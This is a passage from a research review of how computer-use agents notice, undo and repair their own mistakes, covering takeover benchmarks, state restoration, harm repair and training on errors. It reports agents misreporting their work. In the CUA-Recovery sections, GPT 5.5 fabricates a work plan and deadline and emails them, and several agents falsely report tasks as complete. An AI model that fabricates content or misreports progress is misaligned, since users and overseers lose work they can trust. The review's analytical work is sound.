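| Using an unsuitable command or shortcut | 23.1% |
| Lacking knowledge of the program | 22.9% |
| Entering a wrong value or option | 22.8% |
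| Misunderstanding the task | 16.7% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 12.7% |
| Failing to stop when the task is finished or impossible | 11.1% |

They conclude that mistakes in planning and in judging progress are much harder to repair than slips in execution. Misplaced clicks and typing errors usually leave something odd on the next screen, but a formula in the wrong column or a correct edit to the wrong file looks like ordinary work. The wrong tab in the toner order would belong in the second-lowest row.

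Some of these averages rest on few failures. Experts applied the label for failing to stop 13 times and the label for wrong text 21 times. One failure can also have several labels, so the table can't isolate the effect of each type.

Failing to stop can be harder to repair than it looks, because the original agent has often damaged the finished work by carrying on, as in the Chrome example. When OpenCUA took over that run, it continued in the same direction and deleted Bing from the list of search engines.

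### Who ran the test and who judged it

GUI-RobustEval discloses that all its authors work for Alibaba Cloud, which also develops the Qwen-VL models. Qwen3-VL-Plus had the highest awareness rate of any agent tested. It also judged awareness for every agent, including itself, based on the first thought each agent wrote after the handover.

Bu and colleagues compared these judgements with human ones on 200 samples. The judge matched the human judgements on 97% of its own model's outputs, 96% of UI-TARS's and 97% of OpenCUA-7B's, so it doesn't seem to favour its own model's outputs. The check included no outputs from a GPT model.

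Success rate is less open to this kind of bias, but it depends on several abilities. An agent can diagnose a mistake correctly and still miss the button that would fix it. GPT 5.1's success rate more than doubled at every depth when Jedi-7B located the targets for it.

### Long tasks with a recorded answer at every step

CUA-Recovery builds on MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a calendar and several shops. Its user is Michael Scott, the manager in the television series *The Office*. Most of the original tasks take a capable agent only 20 to 45 steps, so Hu and colleagues wrote a program that joins them into longer ones.

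The program looks for a value that one task produces and another needs. For example, if the second task originally told the agent to order 60 cartridges, the agent must now get that number from the first task. A mistake in the first task can then spread into the second. The median combined task contains three original tasks and should take an efficient agent about 85 to 150 steps.

Before any agent tries a task, the program carries it out on a fresh copy of the data and records the correct value at every stage. Comparing the agent's values with the correct ones helps locate the root-cause step in a failed run. Ten graduate students in AI then labelled the failures by hand. The test has 2,250 starting states, taken from 619 failed runs by six agents on 100 tasks.

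In their labels, 36.1% of root causes were perception errors, which include misreading a value or misjudging how far the task has progressed. Another 21.2% were planning errors, and 19.1% were execution errors. The remaining 23.5% were cases where the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

GPT 5.5 made a planning error when it had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It opened the mail program without opening the document, invented a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of June 26, and sent them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made an execution error when it had to add five events to a shared online calendar. It created all five in the computer's local calendar instead. Each click landed where the agent intended, and the events appeared on the screen, but nobody received an invitation.

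The median delay was 17 steps, and 60% of the errors that surfaced did so only at the last step. That share is high partly because the last step is often the agent's announcement that it has finished. A false announcement makes the failure explicit to a reader of the record, even if nothing on the screen has changed.

The figures on mistake types and delays come mostly from weaker models. The three open models (EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B) supplied 83% of the starting states, and GPT 5.5 supplied 69, or 3%. Stronger agents may make a different mix of mistakes.

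### The usual order from Sweetgreen

In one task, the agent has to place the user's usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. The request doesn't specify the order, so the agent has to look it up in the order history. Kimi-K3 failed to open the history at step 3 and continued without it. The error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that the task was complete.

A takeover at depth 0 begins right after step 3. To recover, the agent only has to notice that it hasn't seen the history and open it. A model that Hu and colleagues trained for recovery did this and completed the order.

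A takeover at depth 25 begins after step 28. The agent has only the 20 most recent screenshots, so it sees a run already under way but not the failure at step 3. The error won't become explicit for another 15 steps. To recover, the agent has to ask how it knows what the usual order is, without any cue on the screen to do so. It must then find the history, check the choices already made against it, and correct them.

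In another failure with a similarly long series of wrong steps, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command for reading documents, but the text never reached the terminal. The terminal showed an empty prompt, ready for input. The agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps. To recover, it needed only to reconsider its explanation, because every screenshot showed the empty prompt, whereas the agent in the Sweetgreen order would have had to look for evidence.

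### How six agents did on their own failures

Hu and colleagues had each agent continue from states in its own failed runs, with up to 100 more steps and no warning. Each cell in the table shows the error-awareness rate followed by Pass@3, both in percent.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
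| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

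Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness, 44.0% at depth 5, but completed none of the tasks at that depth. GPT 5.5 had the highest Pass@3 at any depth, rescuing 25.5% of its failures within three tries at depth 20.

Partial scores were much higher. GPT 5.5 satisfied between 55% and 69% of the weighted requirements on its tasks, depending on the depth. These scores include work done before the handover, so they overstate what the agent added afterwards. They still mean that a run could be well advanced and fail because of one or two requirements.

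### Why awareness can rise while success falls

Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its Pass@3 fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, and its Pass@3 fell from 7.7% to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that as a mistake spreads, it leaves more traces for the agent to notice, but the screenshot needed to diagnose it drops out of the agent's record.

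An agent that takes over later also has more to repair. If the toner agent takes over before using the wrong number, it only has to read the right tab. If it takes over twenty-five steps later, it may also have to correct the order form, the budget and a draft email.

The explanation is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. Awareness and success both fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B over the same interval, and the results for the strongest agents come from very few cases. GPT 5.5 has 69 states, an average of fewer than 12 per depth, so its fall of 6.6 points amounts to about one state. Claude has 139 states, and its 7.7% at depth 20 could be one success in 13.

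The set of failures also changes with depth. A failure has no state at depth 25 if the run ended sooner, and Hu and colleagues leave out any takeover point after the step where the error became explicit, so the number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25. The deeper groups contain only errors that took a long time to show, and these errors may be harder to repair at any depth. Following the same 231 failures from depth 0 to depth 25 would separate the effect of waiting from the difficulty of the mistake.

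Leaving out those later points also keeps the awareness rate low, because agents have to suspect a problem before, or just as, it becomes obvious to a person who knows the correct answer. A rate of 20% here therefore doesn't mean that agents miss four out of five obvious mistakes.

GUI-RobustEval can't settle whether awareness rises with depth, because Bu and colleagues give each agent a single awareness rate for all depths combined.

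### Noticing a problem without repairing it

Hu and colleagues also compared runs in which the agent recognised the inherited error with runs in which it did not. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the first group passed the final check, compared with 12.2% of the second. Every agent did better when it recognised the error, but by no more than 6.3 percentage points. Even if recognising the error caused the whole difference, an agent that did so in every run would still fail about 84% of the time.

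One reason is that even a vague suspicion about the earlier work counts as awareness. The toner agent would count as aware if it suspected that the supplier's price had changed, checked the price, and returned to the order satisfied, without ever considering the wrong tab.

Hu and colleagues report that agents often left the affected data unchanged after recognising a problem, or repaired only some of its consequences. In some cases the damage could no longer be repaired, as when GPT 5.5 had already emailed the invented work plan. An agent that repairs everything still has to finish the task it failed the first time, and an unrelated mistake can make it fail again.

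Some of the runs classed as unaware may have succeeded because the agent corrected its mistake without commenting on it, for example by clicking the right menu after the wrong one. In others there may have been little to notice. Running out of steps was the labelled cause of 12.7% of failures, and an agent given up to 100 more steps might only need to continue. The same applies to some of the 10.8% that ended because the agent stopped too early.

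It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between aware and unaware runs awareness causes. Mistakes that are easy to notice may also be easy to repair, which would widen the gap even if awareness had no effect. Agents that notice a mistake without saying so, or too late to be counted as aware, would narrow the gap by raising the success rate of the "unaware" group.

A more direct experiment would tell the agent that something had gone wrong and measure how much that helped. Hu and colleagues wrote such a prompt, which warns of serious errors without giving their type or location, but their published results cover only the version without the warning. If a warning barely changed the success rate, the main difficulty would be diagnosing and repairing errors, and better detection alone would help little.

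### How far to trust the scores

Both tests measure awareness from what an agent writes. On GUI-RobustEval, GUI-Owl-7B recognised an error in only 5.9% of its takeovers but completed at least 8.1% of cases at every depth, so some of its successes came without any recognition in its first thought. The awareness that Bu and colleagues measured is therefore not a prerequisite for recovery, although they describe awareness as one. Awareness that the model doesn't put into writing may still be necessary.

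CUA-Recovery may also count an agent as unaware if it notices the error late. The judge's instructions set no limit on how late the agent can notice, but an appendix says the measure covers the agent's first three pieces of reasoning. If the appendix is right, an agent that took over the Sweetgreen run at depth 25 and discovered the missing history ten steps later would count as unaware.

Neither test reports how often agents suspect an error when there isn't one. An agent that began every takeover by saying the earlier work contained a mistake could reach 100% awareness without detecting anything. The tests could expose this by also handing over correct runs. GUI-RobustEval may already include such cases if its depth 0 stops before the mistake, but its single awareness figure doesn't separate them.

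OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Terra judged success in CUA-Recovery by checking each requirement against the record of actions, the terminal output and the screenshots. On 80 tasks that people also judged, it passed none that they had marked as failed, but it failed 5 of the 20 that they had marked as passed. Real success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. This comparison covered only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-32B, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally strict with GPT 5.5, which is also an OpenAI model.

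The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. Across the six agents, including GPT 5.5, the highest pass rate for single runs was 34.7% when aware and 31.1% when unaware, but no agent exceeded 25.5% on Pass@3. Pass@3 counts tasks where at least one of three runs succeeds, so it shouldn't be lower than the single-run rate. The two figures probably use different checks, because the comparison of aware and unaware runs relies on the task's final verifier, while Pass@3 requires every item on the checklist. The 15.6% and 12.2% can still be compared with each other, but not with the Pass@3 scores.

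### Mistakes the agent has already failed to repair

An agent that takes over its own failures faces only the mistakes it didn't repair the first time. This lowers its score, which can even fall as the agent gets better at recovering.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, 80 visible and 20 hidden. It repairs 90% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones, or 74 in total, which leaves 8 visible and 18 hidden. If researchers build a takeover test from these 26 mistakes and the agent has the same chance of repairing each kind as before, it repairs about 9 of them. The test therefore gives a repair rate of 35% for an agent that repairs 74% of all its mistakes.

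Now suppose a better version repairs 95% of the visible mistakes and the same 10% of the hidden ones. Its true repair rate rises to 78%. But its own failures now contain only 4 visible mistakes and the same 18 hidden ones. It repairs between 5 and 6 of these 22, or about 25%, so its score drops by ten percentage points even though the agent has improved.

The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever some mistakes are easier to repair than others, and it makes the rows of the CUA-Recovery table hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 completed no tasks at three of the six depths, while EvoCUA-32B completed a few at every depth. Claude may be worse at recovering, or it may have repaired its easier mistakes during the original runs and left only hard ones for the test.

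GUI-RobustEval avoids part of this problem by giving every agent the same cases, but the way those cases were selected still affects some agents more than others. The cases come from the failures of 12 agents, including UI-TARS, GUI-Owl-7B and two OpenCUA models, so those agents are tested on some mistakes they have already failed to repair. GPT 5.1 and the Qwen3-VL models were not among the 12, which may account for part of Qwen3-VL-Plus's lead over the open models in the table.

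Researchers could test each agent on the other agents' failures as well as its own. Hu and colleagues did this only with the model they had trained, which took over states from three of the six agents. Even testing every agent this way would leave out the mistakes that agents repair in ordinary use. To include those, researchers would have to search successful runs for errors that the agent later corrected, and start some of the takeovers there.

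## Whether agents can undo what they have done

In a takeover test, an agent counts as recovered if it finishes the task by any route. The test doesn't show whether the agent can put the software back as it was before the mistake. An agent needs this skill, called state restoration, whenever something left over from the mistake would spoil the next attempt, as the 40 cartridges still in the basket would.

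### Why a desktop has no general undo

The undo command reverses only changes recorded by the program it runs in. If an agent has changed both a cost in a budget spreadsheet and the contents of a supplier's shopping basket, pressing Ctrl+Z in the spreadsheet restores only the cost. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work across several applications, therefore treats undoing as a series of repairs in each affected program.

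Restoring a saved copy of the whole machine undoes more, but it is often impossible outside a test. The agent in *PrecogUI* (2026) restores saved copies only on emulators (simulated devices) that support this. Elsewhere it presses buttons such as Back, Close or Home and checks the screen to see whether it has returned. A copy of the user's machine also leaves out everything stored on other machines. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's surroundings, records local and remote state together, so a rollback can both remove a new file and reverse a database update. A supplier's website is unlikely to give an agent the access needed to save and restore its data.

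Restoring a full copy also erases good work done since the copy was made. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this on the software around an agent rather than on a desktop. In each of 300 tasks, the program had to reverse an early change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full copy failed every time. Restoring only the values that the early change altered worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was somewhere else, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part. If the toner agent went back from step 45 to a copy made at step 12, it would remove the wrong number but also lose 33 steps of work, much of it probably correct.

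Even after going back, an agent can't be sure it has undone what it did, because the screen doesn't show every file and setting that may have changed.

### Testing the return by carrying on

*Lost in Recovery* turns its strict definition of a restored state, under which the same later actions must lead to the same result, into a test called ReTRACE. For a single action, the condition is

T(f(s), a) = s′

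Here *s* is the state after the mistake, and *f(s)* is the state that the agent returns to. In the original run, action *a* led from the target state to state *s′*. *T* stands for the software's response to an action. Checking every later state in this way would require a correct answer for each one, so ReTRACE checks only the end of the task:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its recorded actions three times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
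2. They pick a point partway through as the target and replay the run up to it.
3. The same model, now under instructions to go off track, takes a wrong action. In the long version it may take up to five.
4. The agent gets a limited number of steps to return to the target.
5. A program replays the rest of the original run. The return counts if the task's own checker accepts the result and the restored screen almost exactly matched the target.

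If an agent ordering toner left the first 40 cartridges in the basket, it would fail the final check because the replayed order would total 100 cartridges.

The replays in step 1 removed more than a third of the candidate cases. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld, only 227 of 1,277 remained. Evidently, the same clicks on a fresh machine don't always give the same result. This is also a problem for search programs that return to an earlier state by resetting and replaying.

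### Left alone, and told where to return

The researchers ran ReTRACE on OSWorld and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of tasks for Windows. In one condition, the agent continued from the wrong state with the original task and the full history. In the other, the researchers told the agent that an error had occurred and asked it to return to a particular state. They also gave it a labelled screenshot of that state and, in most versions, some history or a summary of how the run had reached it.

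Agents left alone rarely undid what they had done. The table shows the share of OSWorld cases in which they did, averaged over three sets of cases, for different step limits.

| Agent | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
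| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In its main results, *Lost in Recovery* puts EvoCUA-32B's average below 1%, slightly lower than some of the figures here.

Telling agents which state to restore raised their success by 17.86 percentage points on average across the two systems. The general models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained more than EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which had extra training for computer use. The researchers suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to return to an earlier state.

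The evidence for that explanation comes mostly from EvoCUA. In a separate check with several model settings, UI-TARS returned from 27–32% of short detours when told to. Its gain over its unprompted rate was about as large as the average gain for all agents. EvoCUA returned from at most 4.4% of short detours on OSWorld, but from up to 20.6% of long ones and 14–20% of the Windows cases. A better test would compare the same model before and after the specialised training.

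### Latent rather than absent

The researchers conclude that the ability to recover is "latent rather than absent", meaning that agents have it but don't use it unless told. This is a fair description of one skill, finding the way back to a known screen. The claim is weaker for recovery as a whole, because the instructions tell the agent that something went wrong and show it what the correct state looked like. The toner agent at step 45 has neither piece of information. If it knew to return to the list of tabs at step 12, it would already have solved most of its problem.

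The low scores of agents left alone are also hard to interpret. Claude's rate fell from 27.0% with two steps to 6.4% with ten, though extra steps can't make an agent less able to go back. Claude probably often closed the unwanted window, reached the target state and then continued its task, as its instructions required. A two-step limit would stop it near the target, but with ten steps it would move on, and replaying the old clicks from its new position would fail. An agent that fixes a mistake and continues therefore counts as failing to restore, even if it would have finished the task.

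As separate evidence that agents seldom try to go back, the researchers report that the agents' written reasoning was much less similar to the wording of the recovery instructions when the agents had not received those instructions. But an agent has little reason to use the wording of instructions it hasn't seen, so the difference is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

The mistakes in ReTRACE also differ from an agent's own. The instructions for straying require a drastic change that leaves the screen looking completely different, and the researchers removed cases in which the wrong state looked too much like the target. This makes the test cleaner but excludes many hidden errors. An agent may also find it easier to leave an unrelated window than to reconsider a choice it made for a reason. CUA-Recovery avoids this weakness by starting from agents' real failures, but it doesn't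 measure restoration separately.

ReTRACE's verdicts are open to some doubt. Human judges reviewed 50 cases in which ReTRACE and GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on whether an agent had restored the target. They sided with ReTRACE 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They preferred the full test to a version without the screen comparison 82% of the time, and to a version without the replay 63% of the time. Because the judges worked from screenshots and records of actions, they could have missed the hidden changes that the replay was meant to catch.

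### Whether going back helps an agent finish

An agent would benefit from being able to return exactly to an earlier state. In one study, researchers took 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B and had another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, identify the step where each went wrong. A program then rebuilt an earlier state by resetting the machine and replaying the recorded actions, and EvoCUA continued from there five times. EvoCUA was more likely to succeed from just before the error, from a random earlier step, or from a step Qwen3.6-Plus recommended than when it started the task over. The advantage was largest when EvoCUA had only a few tries.

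Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting the first half of a task right and a 50% chance of getting the second half right. It succeeds 40% of the time from a fresh start and 50% of the time from the midpoint. Over five tries, the chance of at least one success is 92% from a fresh start and 97% from the midpoint. Returning to the midpoint saves the agent from repeating work it has already done correctly, but this matters less when it has many tries.

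In practice, the agent has to restore the state itself. In a further experiment on OSWorld, Qwen3.6-Plus checked each run for errors. When it found one, it chose an earlier state, and the acting model tried to return to it within ten steps. The agent then resumed its task with the history after that state removed. The table gives the average success rate over two runs of the test, with the spread.

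| Agent | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 |

None of these changes is clearly larger than the spread, and two runs are too few to tell whether any of them is real. The drop for EvoCUA would make sense because it is so poor at going back, but it could also be chance.

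Success rose more in a variation tested three times with Qwen3.5-9B, from 39.38% ± 1.17 to 44.26% ± 1.90. In this variation, the model could see the history up to the target state but not the wrong steps that followed. Three other ways of presenting the history added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Hiding the mistakes may help for the same reason that models in text experiments did better when they couldn't see their past errors. But this was the best of four variations, so the true gain may be smaller.

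It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from restoring the machine's earlier state. The agent had a second model to catch its errors, and the software removed the wrong steps from its record. Both can be done without restoring the machine. A run in which the agent was told of its errors but continued from the machine's current state would help separate these effects.

A failed return to an earlier state can leave an agent worse off, because it may act as if the return had worked. In one run, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. After the attempted return, a terminal window covered the document, but the agent scrolled as if the font menu were still open. In another run, the agent had to align some text to the right. The mouse pointer was already on the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

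### Repairing harm

Restoring an earlier state is not always the best repair. Suppose an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. Deleting the message restores the channel, but colleagues may already have read it. To repair the mistake well, the agent would also check who can open the file, send it to the right channel and tell the people affected.

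This case comes from BackBench, a test in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 50 tasks start on a Linux desktop after an agent has done harm, such as exposing data, losing files or running malicious software. Each situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. The agent learns from its instructions what has happened, so BackBench tests whether it can repair the harm but not whether it would notice it.

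To find out what people want from a repair, Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios and several repair plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices. From these responses, the researchers drew eight qualities to rate, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's wishes. Another 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans.

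The raters in Li and colleagues' study tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. They gave more weight to communication and the user's freedom to choose in scenarios about mental health support, and to speed in those about city traffic. But they often disagreed. On 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, but hurried or confused ratings could also produce such low agreement, so it is safest to treat the preferences as weak tendencies.

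They used the ratings to train a small reward model that predicts which plan people would prefer. For each BackBench task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans, the reward model scored them, and Claude carried out the highest-scoring one. A second system had GPT-4.1 compare the plans using the eight qualities. In a third, Claude worked without a prepared plan.

Human judges compared pairs of the resulting repairs. From their choices, Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer the reward-model system to plain Claude 67% of the time, and the GPT-4.1 system to plain Claude 61% of the time. The difference between the two planning systems was within the margin of error, and an automated judge ranked them in the opposite order. The experiment did not test Claude with a plan picked at random from the ten, so some of the improvement may come from having a plan at all rather than from choosing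 one that people like.

### What users think of an agent that corrects itself

Users also seem to give agents credit for correcting ordinary mistakes. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people set their own task, watched two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines, and voted for the one they preferred. The study covers 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

Users cared most about whether the agent got the task right. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. But when Wang and colleagues examined 100 selected cases more closely, they found that users sometimes favoured an agent that had failed if it had made progress, understood the request or tried to correct itself.

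Agents that more often wrote words such as "retry", "mistake" or "adjust" in their reasoning won more votes and completed more tasks, while agents that repeated the same action did worse. This is only a correlation. The words counted also included "think", so better models may score higher simply because they explain themselves more.

An agent can correct its own mistake and still lose a user's vote. In one example, a user asked two agents to password-protect a PDF and then reopen the file to check it. UI-TARS-1.5 looked under "Export", recognised that this was the wrong menu and found the security settings another way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the "Protect" tab. The user judged Claude's result correct and UI-TARS's only partly correct, and voted for Claude.

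### Actions with no way back

An agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email, however good it is at backtracking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field and finds that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer. When harm is permanent, BackBench instructs its automated judge to give credit for recording the damage, telling the user and preventing a repeat.

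An agent can take more precautions before it acts if it knows which actions are permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a program that sorts each action beforehand into one of four classes: exactly restorable, compensable by a later action, difficult to recover from, and irreversible. It warns that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act unsupervised. The agent also needs a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way to do so. The restoration must not destroy later work, and no permanent effect may have left the system. Emptying the supplier's basket could meet all these conditions. Cancelling a placed order depends on the supplier, and the confirmation email to accounts fails the last condition as soon as the agent sends it.

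These labels need testing too. Experiments in *Can You Undo It?* confirmed several of the program's assumptions about recovery, but showed that restoration could depend on the browser.

For actions that fail these conditions, the main safeguard is to ask the user first, as OpenAI's developer guide requires. *PrecogUI* also recommends explicit confirmation, because its checks detect unexpected screens but don't establish whether the user would approve a transaction.

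Tests often switch off the safeguard of asking the user first. In ReTRACE, the instructions for GPT-5.4 include the line "You can act without asking for confirmation", and those for Claude on OSWorld forbid it from asking the user questions. This is reasonable on a disposable machine with nobody there to answer, but it means the scores don't show how often these agents would stop before an irreversible step.

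Users tire of questions. In Computer Agent Arena, agents that asked the user one or two questions won most often, and those that asked none or many did worse. Most of these questions were requests to clarify the task, so the result may not apply to confirmations. The toner task would need only two confirmations, one before the order and one before the email. Their wording would matter more than their number. A prompt that included the source of the quantity, such as "Order 40 cartridges, the figure on the 2024 tab?", would show the user the mistake while it can still be corrected.

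## Training agents on mistakes, first staged and then their own

Agents learn much of their skill by copying demonstrations of people completing tasks with few or no mistakes. In a demonstration of the toner order, the person opens the right tab, enters 60 in the form and records the right cost. Such demonstrations don't include a form that already holds the wrong number, so the agent has no example to follow when it enters one itself.

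Zhang and colleagues found that training on successful steps alone lowered a phone agent's recovery rate. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a related problem at an earlier stage of training, when a general model learns to locate buttons, read text and describe screens. They showed the model the screens before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. After the screen training, the model recognised only 21.6% of failed actions, down from 51.1%, and 94.4% of successful ones, up from 74.5%, so it had mainly become more likely to assume that an action had worked.

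### Wrong actions paired with right ones

ByteDance's *UI-TARS* (2025) learns from people's corrections of the mistakes it makes while practising tasks. Some training examples pair the wrong action with the right one for the same screen. Others keep the mistake in the history and show a good next step. For example, if the agent opens a spreadsheet's 2024 tab instead of the 2025 one, the first kind of example teaches it to click 2025 on the original screen. The second kind starts with the 2024 sheet open and teaches it to notice the year and switch tabs.

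The corrected pairs also serve for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For a screen *s*, a wrong action *a* and a corrected action *a′*, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β log[π(a′|s) / π₀(a′|s)] − β log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an action, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model originally gave the 2024 tab a probability of 60% and the 2025 tab 30%. If training changes these to 40% and 50%, then with β = 0.1 the quantity falls from 0.69 to 0.65.

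DPO changes what the agent does on the screen before the mistake, which lowers *p*, the chance of an error. The follow-up examples give the agent practice at repairing errors, to raise *r*, the share of errors that it repairs.

*GUITAR* (2026), a study of where agents fail, compared a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS before and after DPO on three tasks. The error rate fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points on the kind of action that improved more. The two versions' most error-prone screens overlapped by about 78%, so most of the trouble spots remained after DPO. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't measure recovery.

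The difference between avoiding and repairing mistakes may also help explain why EvoCUA almost never undid its detours in the restoration tests. The researchers who ran those tests suspected that training on runs that only move forward had weakened this ability. But *EvoCUA* (2026) describes a method that also trains the agent on failed runs, using error analysis and self-correction. The agent scored 56.7% on OSWorld. An agent can evidently learn from its failures and still be poor at undoing its detours, perhaps because much of this training teaches it to choose better the first time.

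### Practice at judging, undoing and trying again

Wu, Ma and colleagues gave their phone agent three exercises before it learned whole tasks:

1. In action verification, the model sees two consecutive screens and decides whether an action achieved its purpose.
2. In action reversal, it sees an action and its result, then chooses the right way to undo it from several options.
3. In mistake-informed reattempt, it tries to locate an item on the screen. If it misses, it learns which location was wrong and tries again.

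The table shows how the exercises changed the results on the first two skills.

| Model | Failed actions recognised | Successful actions recognised | Correct way to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, before screen training | 51.1% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| After ordinary screen training | 21.6% | 94.4% | 40.7% |
| After screen training with the exercises | 93.5% | 81.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

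The exercises brought a small model to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test questions closely resembled the exercises and came from the same collections of phone recordings.

After the exercises, the model also gained more from being told it had missed. On ScreenSpot, a test of locating items on a screen, the model with ordinary training found 83.6% of the targets at first and 84.8% after two corrections. Three independent guesses would have worked better, with at least one correct for 87.2% of targets. With the exercises, the model rose from 85.1% to 89.6% after two corrections, compared with 87.4% for three independent guesses. Unlike a working agent, though, the model did not have to detect its own misses. It was told when it had missed, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

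### Turning successful recordings into mistakes

The next stage of GUI-Reflection trains the agent on complete tasks. The recordings it uses contain almost no errors, so Wu, Ma and colleagues add mistakes to them in two ways.

One way to stage a mistake is to change the task so that a correct action becomes wrong. Suppose a recording shows somebody opening Google Calendar. A language model rewrites the task to require a different calendar app, then writes the next step, in which the agent recognises that it has opened the wrong app and presses Back. The program then adds a step in which the agent opens the right app. Assuming that Back restores the earlier screen exactly makes it possible to build these examples without a live phone, but the assumption can be false when the wrong action has left something behind, such as an item in a basket.

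The other way is to insert an action that leaves the screen unchanged, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. The agent's reasoning for the next, correct action then mentions the useless one.

In the final stage, the agent practises on live phone emulators and learns from its own mistakes. When a run fails, a model finds the first wrong action and writes two corrections, one with the action the agent should have taken and one with the best action on the screen that followed. The program also keeps the correct steps before the mistake, whereas the usual method discards failed runs entirely.

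To test these stages, Wu, Ma and colleagues trained agents on easier phone tasks and measured their success on harder ones.

| Training | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|
| No staged mistakes, practice on successful runs only | 14.58% |
| Staged mistakes, practice on successful runs only | 23.61% |
| Staged mistakes, practice with corrections of the agent's own mistakes | 34.72% |

Both additions helped a good deal, but the last one taught the agent several things at once: the right action in place of its mistake, how to respond after a mistake, and all the correct steps in runs that the usual method would have discarded. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from fewer mistakes rather than better recovery. On AndroidWorld, the finished agent completed 34.5% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-7B, a difference of less than two tasks out of 116.

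### Reflections on human mistakes

*OpenCUA* (2025) trained agents on human demonstrations that include the demonstrators' mistakes. Its dataset, AgentNet, contains more than 22,000 demonstrations from three operating systems. A model compares the screens before and after each step and writes a reflection on what happened. The agent learns from this written reasoning as well as from the actions. The largest version, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, then the best result for an open model.

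The agents still had trouble with some of the simplest mistakes. *OpenCUA*'s review of failures describes some agents that repeated a wrong action when it had no visible effect and others that kept acting after the task was done.

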